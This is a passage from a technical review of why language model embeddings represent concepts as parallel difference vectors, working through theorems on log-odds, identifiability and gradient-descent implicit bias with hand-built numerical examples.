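Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, instead stated conditions for exact parallelograms using a shifted version of PMI. Allen and Hospedales found this quantity unmotivated. They also criticised a lemma about parallelograms, because a shape whose opposite sides have equal length is not always a parallelogram. For example, folding a paper parallelogram along its diagonal leaves the length of each side unchanged, but opposite sides are no longer parallel. Ethayarajh and colleagues replied in a later revision that Allen and Hospedales offer no systematic evidence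 that their mapping holds in practice. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, drop the requirement of equal length and explain only why the lines are parallel. According to Jiang and colleagues, this explanation and the one by Ethayarajh and colleagues both still assume matching probability ratios.

Analogies can still work when the ratio condition holds only approximately. Korchinski and colleagues started with a model in which the condition is exact, where each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes that independently affect which words appear near it. Analogies still worked well after they added random noise to the co-occurrence table and deleted 85% of the words. On Wikipedia text, analogies also largely survived when they erased the direct co-occurrences of paired words, such as "king" with "queen". This suggests that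 the direction comes from how each word relates to the rest of the vocabulary. But their noise was independent from one entry to the next. If royal words all deviate in the same way, as in the examples above, averaging over more words will not remove the deviation. They also note that their model leaves out hierarchies of attributes and words with several meanings.

### A table of log-odds for a real model

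A check on a real model can go as follows.

1. Choose word pairs in which every word is a single token. They should vary in other respects, such as rank, age and occupation, because a list of royal pairs cannot reveal that the concept depends on royalty.
2. Write neutral prompts on varied topics, which any of the words could follow. Prompts that end in "the" avoid the choice between "a" and "an".
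3. Add some prompts that settle the concept, because proportionality is too easy to pass on neutral prompts alone.
4. For each prompt and pair, subtract the model's score for one word from its score for the other. This gives the log-odds exactly, with no need to sample any text.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Prompt | woman/man | girl/boy | actress/actor | queen/king | heroine/hero |
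|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone was looking at the | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.55 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| The letter came from the | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The photograph shows the | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| She introduced herself as the | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.45 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The first check is for equality. The columns for woman/man and girl/boy agree in every row, so the two difference vectors have the same projection onto the span of these contexts. The values can differ between rows because the proof only requires agreement within each row.

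For pairs that fail, the next step is to plot their log-odds against those of woman/man. The points for actress/actor lie on a straight line through the origin with a slope of 0.5. If this relationship held in every text, then by the lemma of Marconato and colleagues the two difference vectors would be parallel, and the part of the actress/actor vector that affects predictions would be half as long as that of the woman/man vector.

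The points for queen/king also form a straight line with a slope of 1, but the line misses the origin by 1.1. This pair therefore fails both tests, though it passes the older ratio condition. An offset of 1.1 would arise if women were 25% of commoners and 50% of royals, or if "queen" were more common relative to "king" than "woman" is to "man". Other royal pairs can help distinguish these explanations. If "princess" and "prince" show the same offset, the concept probably depends on royalty. Otherwise, the cause is more likely to be the frequency of the particular words. In either case, context shifts the log-odds of both pairs equally, so the failure is minor for tracking or changing the concept.

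The points for heroine/hero do not lie on a line at all. When a single pair behaves like this, its words most likely differ in more than the concept, and "hero" is often used for women. The problem is more serious if a whole group of pairs differs from the rest in only some prompts, for example if royal pairs differ from common ones only in prompts about monarchy. The concept then interacts with another one and needs more than one direction.

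The table's rank is the number of dimensions that the projected difference vectors span, and therefore the number of directions. If all the columns are multiples of one column, the rank is 1. A real table will almost never have a rank of exactly 1, so it is more useful to measure how much of its variation a single direction accounts for. Repeating the calculation on shuffled pairs, such as "queen" with "boy", gives a baseline. Each prompt adds at most one dimension to the span. Thirty prompts therefore cover at most 30 of the 4,096 dimensions in the smallest LLaMA-2, and two pairs that match on all thirty can still differ on the next one.

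## Undefined probabilities and the subspace that is projected out

The theorem of Jiang and colleagues covers only the part of each difference vector that lies in the span of the neutral context vectors. They leave out the rest because some probabilities in the latent conditional model are exactly 0. In that model, a text that fixes the gender as female rules out every male word. After "She introduced herself as the", the true probability of "man" is 0, so the odds of "woman" against "man" have a zero denominator and the log-odds are infinite.

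A softmax model cannot give any text a probability of exactly zero, because exp(f(x)·g(y)) is positive for any finite vectors. Marconato and colleagues note that such models therefore give some probability even to texts that never occur, so they can never match the true distribution exactly. They can come close, however, since log-odds of 13.9, for example, are odds of about 1.1 million to 1.

A probability of zero also constrains the vectors less than a nonzero one does. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.8 for "woman" and 0 for "man", and a model gives "woman" 0.8 and keeps "man" below 0.0001. The dot product of the context vector with the difference vector must exceed ln 8,000, which is about 9, so it could be 10, 14 or 50. In a neutral context, the dot product must be −1.099 for every pair. The proof subtracts one such equation from another, but two dot products that only have to exceed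 9 could differ by any amount.

### What the projection discards

The undetermined subspace consists of all directions perpendicular to every neutral context vector. The projection discards the part of each difference vector that lies in this subspace. That part has no effect on the pair's log-odds in any neutral context, but it can have a large effect in other contexts.

Two more entries in each vector of the four-word example make this visible. Let the output vectors be

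g(man) = (0, 0, 0, 0), g(woman) = (1, 0, 5, 0), g(king) = (0, 1, 0, 0), g(queen) = (1, 1, 0, 5)

The step from man to woman is then (1, 0, 5, 0) and the step from king to queen is (1, 0, 0, 5). The neutral context vectors have zeros in the last two entries.

| Text fixes | Context vector | man | woman | king | queen | Log-odds, both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1.099, −1.386, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.099 |
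| royal | (−1.099, 6, 0, 0) | 0.0019 | 0.0006 | 0.748 | 0.249 | −1.099 |
| female | (−1.099, −1.386, 3, 3) | below 0.000001 | 0.80 | below 0.000001 | 0.20 | 13.9 |
| male | (−1.099, −1.386, −3, −3) | 0.80 | below 0.000001 | 0.20 | below 0.000001 | −16.1 |

These are good predictions, and the two pairs have equal log-odds in every row. But the difference vectors have a dot product of 1 and a squared length of 26 each, so their cosine similarity is 1/26, or about 0.04. The neutral contexts span the plane of the first two entries. Both difference vectors project onto that plane as (1, 0, 0, 0), so their cosine similarity there is 1. The theorem holds, but the projection discards 25/26 of each vector's squared length, including everything that responds to a word like "she".

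Jiang and colleagues motivate the projection by saying that a difference vector's behaviour is hard to predict along the context vectors that fix the concept, but their formula does not project out the span of those vectors. The context vectors that fix female or male include the last two rows of the table and, for a text about a royal woman, (−1.099, 6, 3, 3). These span the first two axes and the direction (0, 0, 1, 1). Removing that whole span would leave (0, 0, 2.5, −2.5) of the step from man to woman and (0, 0, −2.5, 2.5) of the step from king to queen, which point in opposite directions. A context vector that fixes the concept usually lies partly in the neutral span, because it also carries information about everything else in the text.

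### Concepts with even odds

For a perfectly balanced concept, the projected difference vectors are zero, as the two-entry version of the example showed. This can happen even if the model handles the concept very well. In the four-entry version, even odds would make the neutral context vectors begin with 0. A text that fixes female, with the context vector (0, −1.386, 3, 3), would still produce log-odds of 15 for both pairs, but the theorem would give no direction for the concept.

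A concept that is almost balanced also causes practical trouble. Singular values measure how far a set of vectors extends along each of several perpendicular directions. With 25% women, the two neutral context vectors have singular values of about 6.2 and 1.3. With 49% women, the vectors begin with λ = −0.04 instead of −1.099, and the smaller singular value falls to about 0.05 while the larger stays at about 6.2. Exact algebra still recovers the direction (1, 0, 0, 0), but anyone who treats small singular values as noise would discard it.

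This should be less of a problem with real prompts, which rarely leave a concept at exactly its base rate. The proof only requires the pairs to agree within each context. Suppose one neutral prompt leans slightly male, with the context vector (−0.4, 2, 0, 0), and another leans slightly female, with (0.4, 2, 0, 0). Both pairs have log-odds of −0.4 for the first prompt and 0.4 for the second, which average to zero. The two vectors span the first two axes, so the projected difference vector is (1, 0, 0, 0) again. For a balanced concept, the direction comes entirely from prompts that lean one way or the other, and the latent conditional model has no such prompts.

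### Words that the context rules out

In the latent conditional model, neither "man" nor "woman" can follow a text about a royal person, so their true log-odds are undefined. The log-odds condition still requires the model's log-odds to be −1.099 there, because the text is neutral for female. The argument that independent concepts meet the condition applies only to contexts that either word can follow. A model could approximate the true probabilities arbitrarily closely and still fail the condition.

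Here is such a model with three entries per vector:

g(man) = (0, 0, 0), g(woman) = (1, −5, 0), g(king) = (1.262, 7.386, −4.614), g(queen) = (2.262, 7.386, −9.614)

| Text fixes | Context vector | man | woman | king | queen | Log-odds, woman against man | Log-odds, queen against king |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (−1.099, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.099 | −1.099 |
| royal | (−1.099, 1, 0) | 0.002 | 0.000004 | 0.749 | 0.250 | −6.099 | −1.099 |
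| common | (−1.099, 0, 1) | 0.749 | 0.250 | 0.002 | 0.000004 | −1.099 | −6.099 |

The true probabilities after a royal text are 0, 0, 0.75 and 0.25, so the model is off by at most about 0.002. Increasing the magnitude of the second and third entries of g(king), and changing g(queen) to match, would shrink the error further without changing the difference vectors. The three neutral contexts span the whole space this time, so the projection removes nothing. The difference vectors are (1, −5, 0) and (1, 0, −5), with a cosine similarity of 0.04, so they are almost at right angles even though the concepts are independent and the predictions are nearly perfect.

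The royal text constrains only queen and king, and the common text constrains only woman and man. The text that fixes nothing is the one context that constrains both pairs, so the subtraction in the proof shows only that the two difference vectors have the same dot product with that text's context vector. This is a very weak version of the theorem, because any two nonzero projections onto a single line are parallel.

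With m concepts, a pair is constrained by the 2^(m−1) contexts that leave each of the other m − 1 concepts open or set it to the pair's own value. Two pairs that differ in k of the other concepts share 2^(m−1−k) of these contexts. Among the eight words for royal, adult and female, king/queen shares two contexts with prince/princess and one with boy/girl. Correct probabilities determine 16 of the 36 log-odds that the condition covers for each of these three concepts. With ten concepts, they determine 262,144 of about ten million for each, or 2.6%.

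The theorem therefore holds for well-trained models only in a narrower form. If a concept is independent of the others and the model has the right probabilities wherever they are positive, the difference vectors of two word pairs for that concept have the same projection onto the span of the neutral contexts that all four words can follow.

Jiang and colleagues take this precaution in their Theorem 7, which is about right angles between concepts that have no path between them in the graph, such as female and royal when they are independent. The theorem covers only contexts that give the word in question a positive probability, and it assumes correct predictions only there. Learning that the person is royal should not change the odds of queen against king, so the difference vector between these words must be at right angles to the resulting change in the context vector. In the three-entry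 model that change is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with (1, 0, −5) is 0. Its dot product with the step from man to woman is −5, which the theorem allows because both words have zero probability in a royal text.

The problem is milder in real text, since a story about a king can easily mention a man. Still, it is a reason to use prompts that any of the words could follow. We can learn little from "The ruler of a kingdom is a" about how the model relates "man" to "woman".

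### What identical predictions determine

The lemma of Marconato and colleagues compares difference vectors in N, the subspace that affects predictions. Let F be the span of all context vectors, neutral or not, and let G be the span of all differences between output vectors. N is the projection of F onto G, and its counterpart for context vectors, M, is the projection of G onto F. (In their notation, P_F and P_G are the projections onto F and G, M is the image of P_F P_G, and N is the set of vectors orthogonal to everything that P_F P_G sends to zero.) For example, if the context vectors fill the plane of the first and second entries, and the output differences fill the plane of the first and third, then M and N are both the first axis, and the second and third entries never affect a probability.

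In general, the dot product of a context vector with an output difference equals the dot product of their projections onto M and N. The two subspaces always have the same number of dimensions, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. Their main result describes all the models that make the same predictions:

**Theorem 5.** Two models give the same next-token probabilities for every text if and only if one invertible linear map takes the M-part of the first model's context vectors to the M-part of the second's, another takes the N-part of the first model's output differences to the N-part of the second's, and together the two maps preserve all dot products.

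The two models must have the same vocabulary, but their vectors can have different numbers of entries. When the vectors have the same number of entries and F and G both fill the whole space (the paper's "diversity condition"), the theorem reduces to an older result, in which one invertible matrix relates the two models' context vectors and its inverse transpose relates their output differences. A simple example is the model with one entry multiplied by ten in the context vectors and divided by ten in the output vectors.

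Without diversity, the rest of the space is unconstrained. Marconato and colleagues show this with their three-token example, in which the first entry of the context vector never affects a probability. Adding a cosine wave to that entry leaves all predictions the same, but no linear map turns the original context vectors into the new ones.

Models with the same predictions still agree on which difference vectors are parallel in N (the paper's Theorem 15). But the full vectors, which include components outside N, can be parallel in one model and not in another. In the original four-word example, the steps from man to woman and from king to queen are both (1, 0). We can add a third entry that is 0 in every context vector and in every output vector except that of "queen", where it is 3. All predictions stay the same, but the steps become (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.32.

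The subspace N and the neutral span are easy to confuse because both leave out directions that certain contexts don't use. N depends on every context and is the same for all concepts, while each concept has its own neutral span, which depends only on the contexts that are neutral for that concept. For the concept female, contexts that contain "she" count towards N but not towards the neutral span.

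In the model with four entries, the two pairs have equal log-odds in all four contexts of the table. By the lemma on proportional log-odds, their difference vectors are therefore parallel in N, even though the cosine similarity between the whole vectors is 0.04. We can add a text about a woman who is a commoner, with the context vector (−1.099, −6, 3, 0). The model correctly predicts "woman" almost with certainty, with log-odds of 13.9 for woman against man. The log-odds for queen against king are −1.099, which favors "king", but this barely affects the model's predictions because neither word is likely. No single factor now relates the two pairs' log-odds in all contexts, so the difference vectors are no longer parallel in N.

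| Where the difference vectors are compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Whole space | 0.04 |
| Neutral span | 1 |
| N, with the four contexts in the table | 1 |
| N, with the female commoner added | 0.04 |

Theorem 15 shows that only parallelism inside N is common to all models with the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues therefore find it puzzling that researchers have repeatedly seen parallel difference vectors without projecting onto anything. Many of these researchers use principal component analysis, which plots vectors along the directions in which they vary most. Large distortions outside M and N would dominate such a plot and hide the parallel lines. The distortions in trained models must therefore be small, but Theorem 5 does not explain why.

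They suggest two explanations. Trained models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, in which case N is the whole space and distortions are impossible. Alternatively, the training algorithm or the architecture may favour certain models among the many with equal predictions. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider diversity easy to satisfy, because a model like GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries per vector. Having more tokens than entries makes diversity possible but does not guarantee it. Still, the first explanation seems likely to be right for most large models, and if it is, the puzzle about N is largely resolved. The question about the neutral span remains, because diversity concerns all contexts together and does not determine how much of the space the neutral ones cover.

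### Nearly identical predictions

Separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that Theorem 5 need not hold even approximately when predictions are close but not identical. They measure the difference between two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which weights each error by how probable the outcome is. For any positive bound on this divergence, however small, there are two models within the bound whose context vectors are far from any linear relation.

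The construction relies on probabilities close to zero. In the first model, all output vectors have the same length and each context vector points mainly towards one of them. Shuffling the output vectors among the tokens, and moving the context vectors along with them, gives a second model with the same most likely token in every context. As the output vectors get longer, that token's probability approaches one in both models and the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The ratios between the probabilities of unlikely tokens still differ between the models, and the geometry depends on those ratios.

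The three-entry model with the royal and common texts is a similar case. A second model also has log-odds of −1.099 for woman against man after a royal text, and for queen against king after a common one. The KL divergence between the two models is only about 0.0025 in each of these contexts and zero in the open one, but the cosine similarity of the difference vectors is 0.04 in the first model and 1 in the second.

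Nielsen and colleagues also found the effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures. Some classifiers performed similarly well but had clearly different representations. The problem is probably worse here than in language, because each picture has one correct label, while most texts have several plausible next words and so provide evidence about more ratios. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations. The researchers also prove that representations must be similar if the models are close by a different measure, based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and tokens. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) continues this work with a distance between logits, the scores that enter the softmax. Both measures give much more weight to errors on unlikely tokens than KL divergence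 does.

### Estimating the projection in a real model

The neutral span of a real model has to be estimated from a sample of prompts. One way to do this is as follows.

1. Collect several hundred neutral prompts on varied topics, all of which could continue with any word from any of the pairs.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the context vector from the last layer, in the form that the model multiplies by the output vectors. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix.
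3. Compute the singular value decomposition of the matrix. This gives a list of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the context vectors extend along it.
4. Keep the k directions with the largest singular values, and project every difference vector onto them.
5. Compare the cosine similarities before and after the projection, and repeat the comparison with shuffled pairs.

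Subtracting the average vector before step 3, as principal component analysis and many software packages do, would be a mistake here because it removes the part that all neutral contexts share, which is where the log-odds condition locates the concept. In the four-word example, both neutral context vectors begin with −1.099. Subtracting their average leaves (0, −3.693) and (0, 3.693), which span only the royal axis, so the projected step from man to woman is zero.

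The shuffled pairs matter because projecting onto few dimensions raises cosine similarities by itself. Two random vectors have an absolute cosine similarity of around 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions, 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.32 in 10. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 would mean little if the similarities for shuffled pairs rose just as much. Projecting the real pairs onto k random directions is another useful control. If that raises the similarities equally, the rise isn't due to the neutral contexts.

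The hardest step is choosing k. Without a cut-off, the projection may do nothing. Prompts that are neutral for female can vary in every other respect, so a few thousand varied prompts will usually include 4,096 linearly independent vectors. These span the whole space of the smallest LLaMA-2, which leaves the undetermined subspace empty. The log-odds condition would then require the whole difference vectors to be equal, so any cosine similarity below 1 would show that the condition fails somewhere.

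Even a tiny failure of this kind can greatly change the cosine similarity. If we add two neutral prompts to the model with four entries, with context vectors (−1.099, 2, 0.01, 0) and (−1.099, 2, 0, 0.01), the log-odds of the two pairs differ by only 0.05 in each prompt. But the four neutral vectors now span the whole space, and the cosine similarity in their span drops from 1 to 0.04. The first two singular values are about 6.9 and 1.7, and the other two are no larger than 0.01. Keeping only the first two directions restores the similarity to 1.

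A real model may have no such gap between large and small singular values, and a small singular value does not prove that a direction is unimportant. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) takes the difference between the output vectors of the two most likely next tokens and measures how much of its squared length lies in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the table of output vectors. The share was high compared with the 5% expected for a random direction, and the tendency of likely tokens to be common ones seems to explain only part of this. Those singular values describe output vectors, not neutral contexts, so the finding does not directly apply here, but it is a good reason to report results for a range of values of k.

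Another way to avoid the choice is to compare the columns of the log-odds table directly. The cosine similarity of two columns weights each direction by how much the prompts use it. With the two extra prompts above, the columns for woman/man and queen/king have a cosine similarity of 0.999. This measure needs shuffled pairs even more than the others, because any two columns that barely vary from prompt to prompt have a similarity near 1 or −1.

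Jiang and colleagues define the projection onto the neutral span but do not describe using it in their experiments. The cosine similarities they report, for both simulated data and LLaMA-2, compare unprojected difference vectors. The paper by Marconato and colleagues is purely theoretical. The projection would be easiest to test in the simulations, because every neutral context can be listed. In the largest simulation with a complete set of contexts, each of the seven concepts has 729 neutral contexts and every vector has only seven entries, so the neutral contexts could well span the whole space and leave nothing undetermined.

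## What training does in the projected-out subspace

The four-entry model is a hand-made example that predicts well even though its two difference vectors are almost at right angles. A trained model instead gets its numbers from gradient descent, which starts from random vectors and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that reduces the prediction error fastest. Jiang and colleagues argue that this procedure tends to produce parallel difference vectors in the whole space, even for concepts that fail the log-odds condition.

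### Two contexts and an exponential loss

Let f₁ be the context vector of a text that fixes female and nothing else, and f₀ that of a text that fixes male and nothing else. Let Δ be the difference vector of a word pair, female minus male. By the softmax identity, the odds of the wrong word against the right one are exp(−f₁·Δ) after the first text and exp(f₀·Δ) after the second. Both should be zero, so training has to reduce the loss

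L = exp(−f₁·Δ) + exp(f₀·Δ)

This is a classification problem with the two context vectors, f₁ and f₀, as examples. Δ contains the weights of a classifier that should give f₁ a positive score and f₀ a negative one. No finite Δ brings the loss to zero, so Δ keeps growing, and the direction of growth is what matters.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives that direction. If a linear classifier can separate the examples, gradient descent turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. As the weights grow, the exponential makes the well-classified examples negligible, so the examples with the smallest scores determine the later steps.

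Every word pair has the same two examples, f₁ and f₀, and therefore the same maximum-margin direction.

**Theorem 4.** If f₁ and f₀ stay fixed, and gradient descent with a suitable step size minimises the sum of this loss over a concept's word pairs, then the cosine similarity between any two of the difference vectors tends to 1.

The proof splits the sum into a separate problem for each pair and applies the result of Soudry and colleagues to each one. The theorem assumes only that f₁ and f₀ differ, which is slightly too weak, because no linear classifier could separate them if one were a positive multiple of the other.

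In the four-entry model, f₁ is (−1.099, −1.386, 3, 3) and f₀ is (−1.099, −1.386, −3, −3). The shortest vector with f₁·Δ ≥ 1 and f₀·Δ ≤ −1 is (0, 0, 1/6, 1/6), so the shared direction is (0, 0, 1, 1), which lies entirely in the undetermined subspace.

But convergence is very slow. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls like 1/t after t steps, while the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls only like 1/log t. Training never removes the starting vectors, so the shared part has to outgrow them. Suppose the two difference vectors start at right angles, as (0, 0, a, 0) and (0, 0, 0, a), and each step adds the same multiple of (0, 0, 1, 1) to both. If a is 0.5, their cosine similarity reaches 0.9 once the odds of the right word are about 700 to 1. If a is 5, it reaches 0.9 at odds of about 10²⁸ to 1, which no real training run will reach. So the theorem is informative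 almost only for models that start with small vectors.

### Training both kinds of vector

In a real model the context vectors change too. The simplest case has one context-side vector u, one output-side vector v and the loss exp(−u·v). Each step of gradient descent multiplies u + v by a number slightly above 1 and u − v by a number slightly below 1. The vectors u and v end up pointing the same way unless they start in exactly opposite directions.

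**Theorem 5.** Suppose gradient descent also trains f₁ and f₀, and these two vectors and all the difference vectors start with equal length and at right angles to one another. Then the difference vectors become parallel to one another and to f₁ − f₀.

The proof relies on symmetry. With this starting condition, all word pairs have the same loss at the start and after every step. Each step therefore adds the same multiple of f₁ − f₀ to every difference vector. The total of these additions grows without limit, so the original differences between the pairs matter less and less. Meanwhile, f₁ − f₀ grows along the sum of the difference vectors, so it aligns with them in the same way that u and v align. The starting condition is plausible because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles and have nearly equal lengths.

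Good predictions require only a large dot product between the two sides, which is a much weaker condition than alignment. In the four-entry model, f₁ − f₀ is (0, 0, 6, 6). Its dot product with each of the two difference vectors is 30 and its cosine similarity with each is 0.69, although the difference vectors are almost at right angles to each other.

### What the simplified loss leaves out

The loss in both theorems leaves out neutral contexts, where the log-odds must settle at finite values, and texts that fix several concepts at once. Jiang and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that probabilities near zero require the largest dot products and so largely determine the directions.

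Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, analysed the full loss that language models minimise, the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual next token. He kept the context vectors fixed and assumed that the loss can get arbitrarily close to its minimum. Under gradient descent, the output vectors then settle, within one subspace, at values that reproduce the log-odds between the tokens that can follow each context. In the directions perpendicular to that subspace, they grow without limit and approach the maximum margin between possible and impossible tokens. This result includes both arguments of Jiang and colleagues.

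But the margin now involves every word and every context, so the difference vectors need not be parallel. Suppose the context vectors are (1, 0) for a text that only a female word can follow, (−1, 0) for one that only a male word can follow, and (0, 1) for one about a royal woman, which only "queen" can follow. In the maximum-margin solution, the difference vector is (1, 0) from "man" to "woman" and (1, 1) from "king" to "queen", and their cosine similarity is 0.71. They differ because training on the third text separates "queen" from the other three words, and no text does the same for "woman".

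The context vectors might adjust if they were free to move. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) builds on an analysis in which every context vector is free, vectors have at least as many entries as there are tokens, and a small penalty discourages long vectors. As the penalty approaches zero, the vectors' directions come to depend only on which tokens can follow which contexts. This information can be written as a table with a row for each token and a column for each context, with 1 where the token can follow the context and 0 where it cannot. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the table's singular value decomposition gives the geometry, exactly in symmetric cases and approximately in others.

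The four words man, woman, king and queen are a symmetric case, so the result can be worked out by hand:

| Contexts in the training data | Cosine similarity of the two steps |
|---|---|
| Only texts that fix one concept (female, male, royal or common) | 1 |
| All nine contexts of the latent conditional model | 0.27 |
| Only texts that fix both concepts | 0 |

With all nine contexts, the table has one direction that separates female from male and another that separates royal from common, each with a singular value of 1.73. A third direction, with a singular value of 1, is an interaction between the two concepts and separates "queen" and "man" from "king" and "woman". The steps from man to woman and from king to queen point the same way along the first direction and opposite ways along the third, so their cosine is (1.73 − 1)/(1.73 + 1) = 0.27.

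If the vectors have enough entries, gradient descent produces difference vectors that are far from parallel, even with two independent concepts, a complete set of contexts and unlimited training. This seriously weakens the claim that gradient descent makes concepts linear in general. The theorems don't cover this case because their loss includes only the contexts in the first row.

### Simulations with random concept graphs

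Jiang and colleagues nevertheless found almost perfect alignment when they trained the latent conditional model. They generated random graphs of concepts and randomly set each concept's probability, given the concepts it depends on, to between 0.3 and 0.7. They then sampled complete lists of concept values, hid random entries and trained the model to predict the full list from the rest. Each vector had as many dimensions as there were concepts.

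The table shows average cosine similarities between difference vectors for the same concept, on the output side, on the context side, and between the two sides.

| Simulation | Output | Context | Between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 concepts | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 concepts | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 concepts | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 concepts | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 concepts | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
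| 7 concepts, trained with Adam | 0.966 | 0.918 | 0.929 |
| 10 concepts, at most 50 patterns of hidden entries | 0.974 | 0.946 | 0.959 |
| 10 concepts, at most 100 patterns | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| 10 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some combinations missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

Matching log-odds cannot explain these numbers, because concepts in a random graph generally depend on one another. The dependence was mild, though, since a concept's log-odds given the concepts it depends on always lay between −0.85 and 0.85, which is small compared with the gaps between possible and impossible words.

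The vectors came out nearly parallel under Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter separately. This is reassuring because language models are usually trained with Adam or something similar. The theorems don't cover such methods because, as Soudry and colleagues warn, they change which direction training prefers.

The number of entries in each vector is a bigger concern. Two concepts give four words, and vectors with two entries have room for a female direction and a royal direction but no separate direction for their interaction. With seven concepts, 128 words share seven dimensions. The high cosines may therefore come largely from a lack of space. Jiang and colleagues also tried fewer entries than concepts, which reduced alignment only a little, but they report no runs with more entries than concepts. A run with three concepts and eight entries would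 test this with little compute.

The last two rows are probably the most realistic, because real vocabularies have no word for most combinations of concepts. Output-side alignment remained strong in those rows, but context-side alignment did not. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger problems may have needed more training, or that the missing combinations add further zero probabilities, which pull the vectors in other directions.

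### How alignment rises and falls during training

How alignment changes during training may matter more than its limit after infinite training. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) solved exactly for alignment throughout training in a small network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear function. The inputs have two yes-or-no properties, shape and colour. They measured alignment as the cosine similarity between the step from circle to square among red items and the same step among blue items.

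To get exact solutions, they used squared error in place of the softmax loss, kept the output weights at their best values throughout and assumed a symmetry between the four classes. The final cosine similarity is then

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

Here νₓ is the strength of the interaction in the inputs divided by the strength of shape itself, and ν_y is the same ratio for the targets that the network learns to produce. If either ratio is zero, the steps become parallel, so targets without the interaction can produce alignment even when the inputs contain it.

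The formula also reproduces the result for the four words. If each word has its own separate input, νₓ is 1, and if each word's target is its row in the table with all nine contexts, ν_y is 1/3. These values give an α of 0.27 again, even though the two theories assume different losses.

Alignment can be much higher during training than at the end. If νₓν_y is below 1 and the cosine starts below its final value, the cosine rises above that value and later falls back. Smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. With very small initial weights, alignment could look perfect and permanent in any training run of practical length. Yang and colleagues confirmed in small image networks that smaller initial weights led to a higher peak.

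More layers help if the targets are better aligned than the inputs. With cosines of 0 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, the theory gives a final cosine of 0.5 for one hidden layer and 0.74 for six. If the layers are separated by ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, alignment depends more on the inputs, and even perfectly clean targets no longer guarantee parallel steps. In very wide networks of the type studied, applying ReLU or a similar function provably never improves alignment at that point. In a test on Gemma 4 E2B, an open Google model, replacing the nonlinear function in the last block with a linear one raised the average cosine for 18 translation concepts from 0.207 to 0.242.

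*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) found a similar rise and fall in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The transformers were trained on artificial languages in which each context has exactly one correct next token. In one language, two colours and four shapes gave eight possible answers. After 30 passes through the data, the context vectors were arranged by shared colour and shape. After 10,000 passes, they had moved towards an arrangement in which all eight answers are equally far apart. In that arrangement, the step from red to blue for circles is at right angles to the step for squares, as in the last row of the table for the four words. In a language with nested grammar, narrow models kept more of the shared structure than wide ones, which fits the suspicion about the number of entries in the simulations.

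Zhao and colleagues caution that language models do not normally go through the same data thousands of times. Short contexts also recur in real text with different continuations, and contexts that leave something open favour parallel steps. The final collapse is therefore probably a poor guide to large language models, and the early phase is probably a better one. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory also predicts that models learn directions with larger singular values first, at least under squared error. In the four-word example, the model would learn female and royal before their interaction.

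How far real training gets depends on the gap in scores between possible and impossible tokens. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) derives how this gap grows for a single context with equally likely continuations. It rises steadily at first and then only logarithmically. With 10 possible tokens out of 32,000, the formula gives a gap of 10.4 after 207 units of training time and a gap of 20.8 after 3.4 million. Training therefore can't reach very large gaps, and the starting vectors and the early phase should have a lasting effect. The initial growth is also slower when more tokens are possible, because each one appears less often. This should work against parallel steps to some extent, since the texts that favour such steps leave other concepts open and so allow more tokens.

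### Context and output differences in LLaMA-2

Theorem 5 predicts that context differences align with the output differences for the same concept. Jiang and colleagues tested this in LLaMA-2 with translated passages from books in four language pairs, such as French and Spanish. For each pair, they averaged the differences between the context vectors and compared the result with the average difference vector for each of 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had collected as word pairs. The French–Spanish context difference was relatively close to the French–Spanish word difference, almost as close to the word differences for related language pairs, and far from those for unrelated concepts.

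This is weaker support than it seems. The dot product of a context difference with a word pair's difference vector is the change in that pair's log-odds from one text to the other. Any competent model gives "año" better odds against "année" after Spanish text than after French text, so the dot product must be positive however the model was trained. Only a cosine close to 1 would support the theorem in particular. The comparison also uses absolute values, which count opposite directions as a match.

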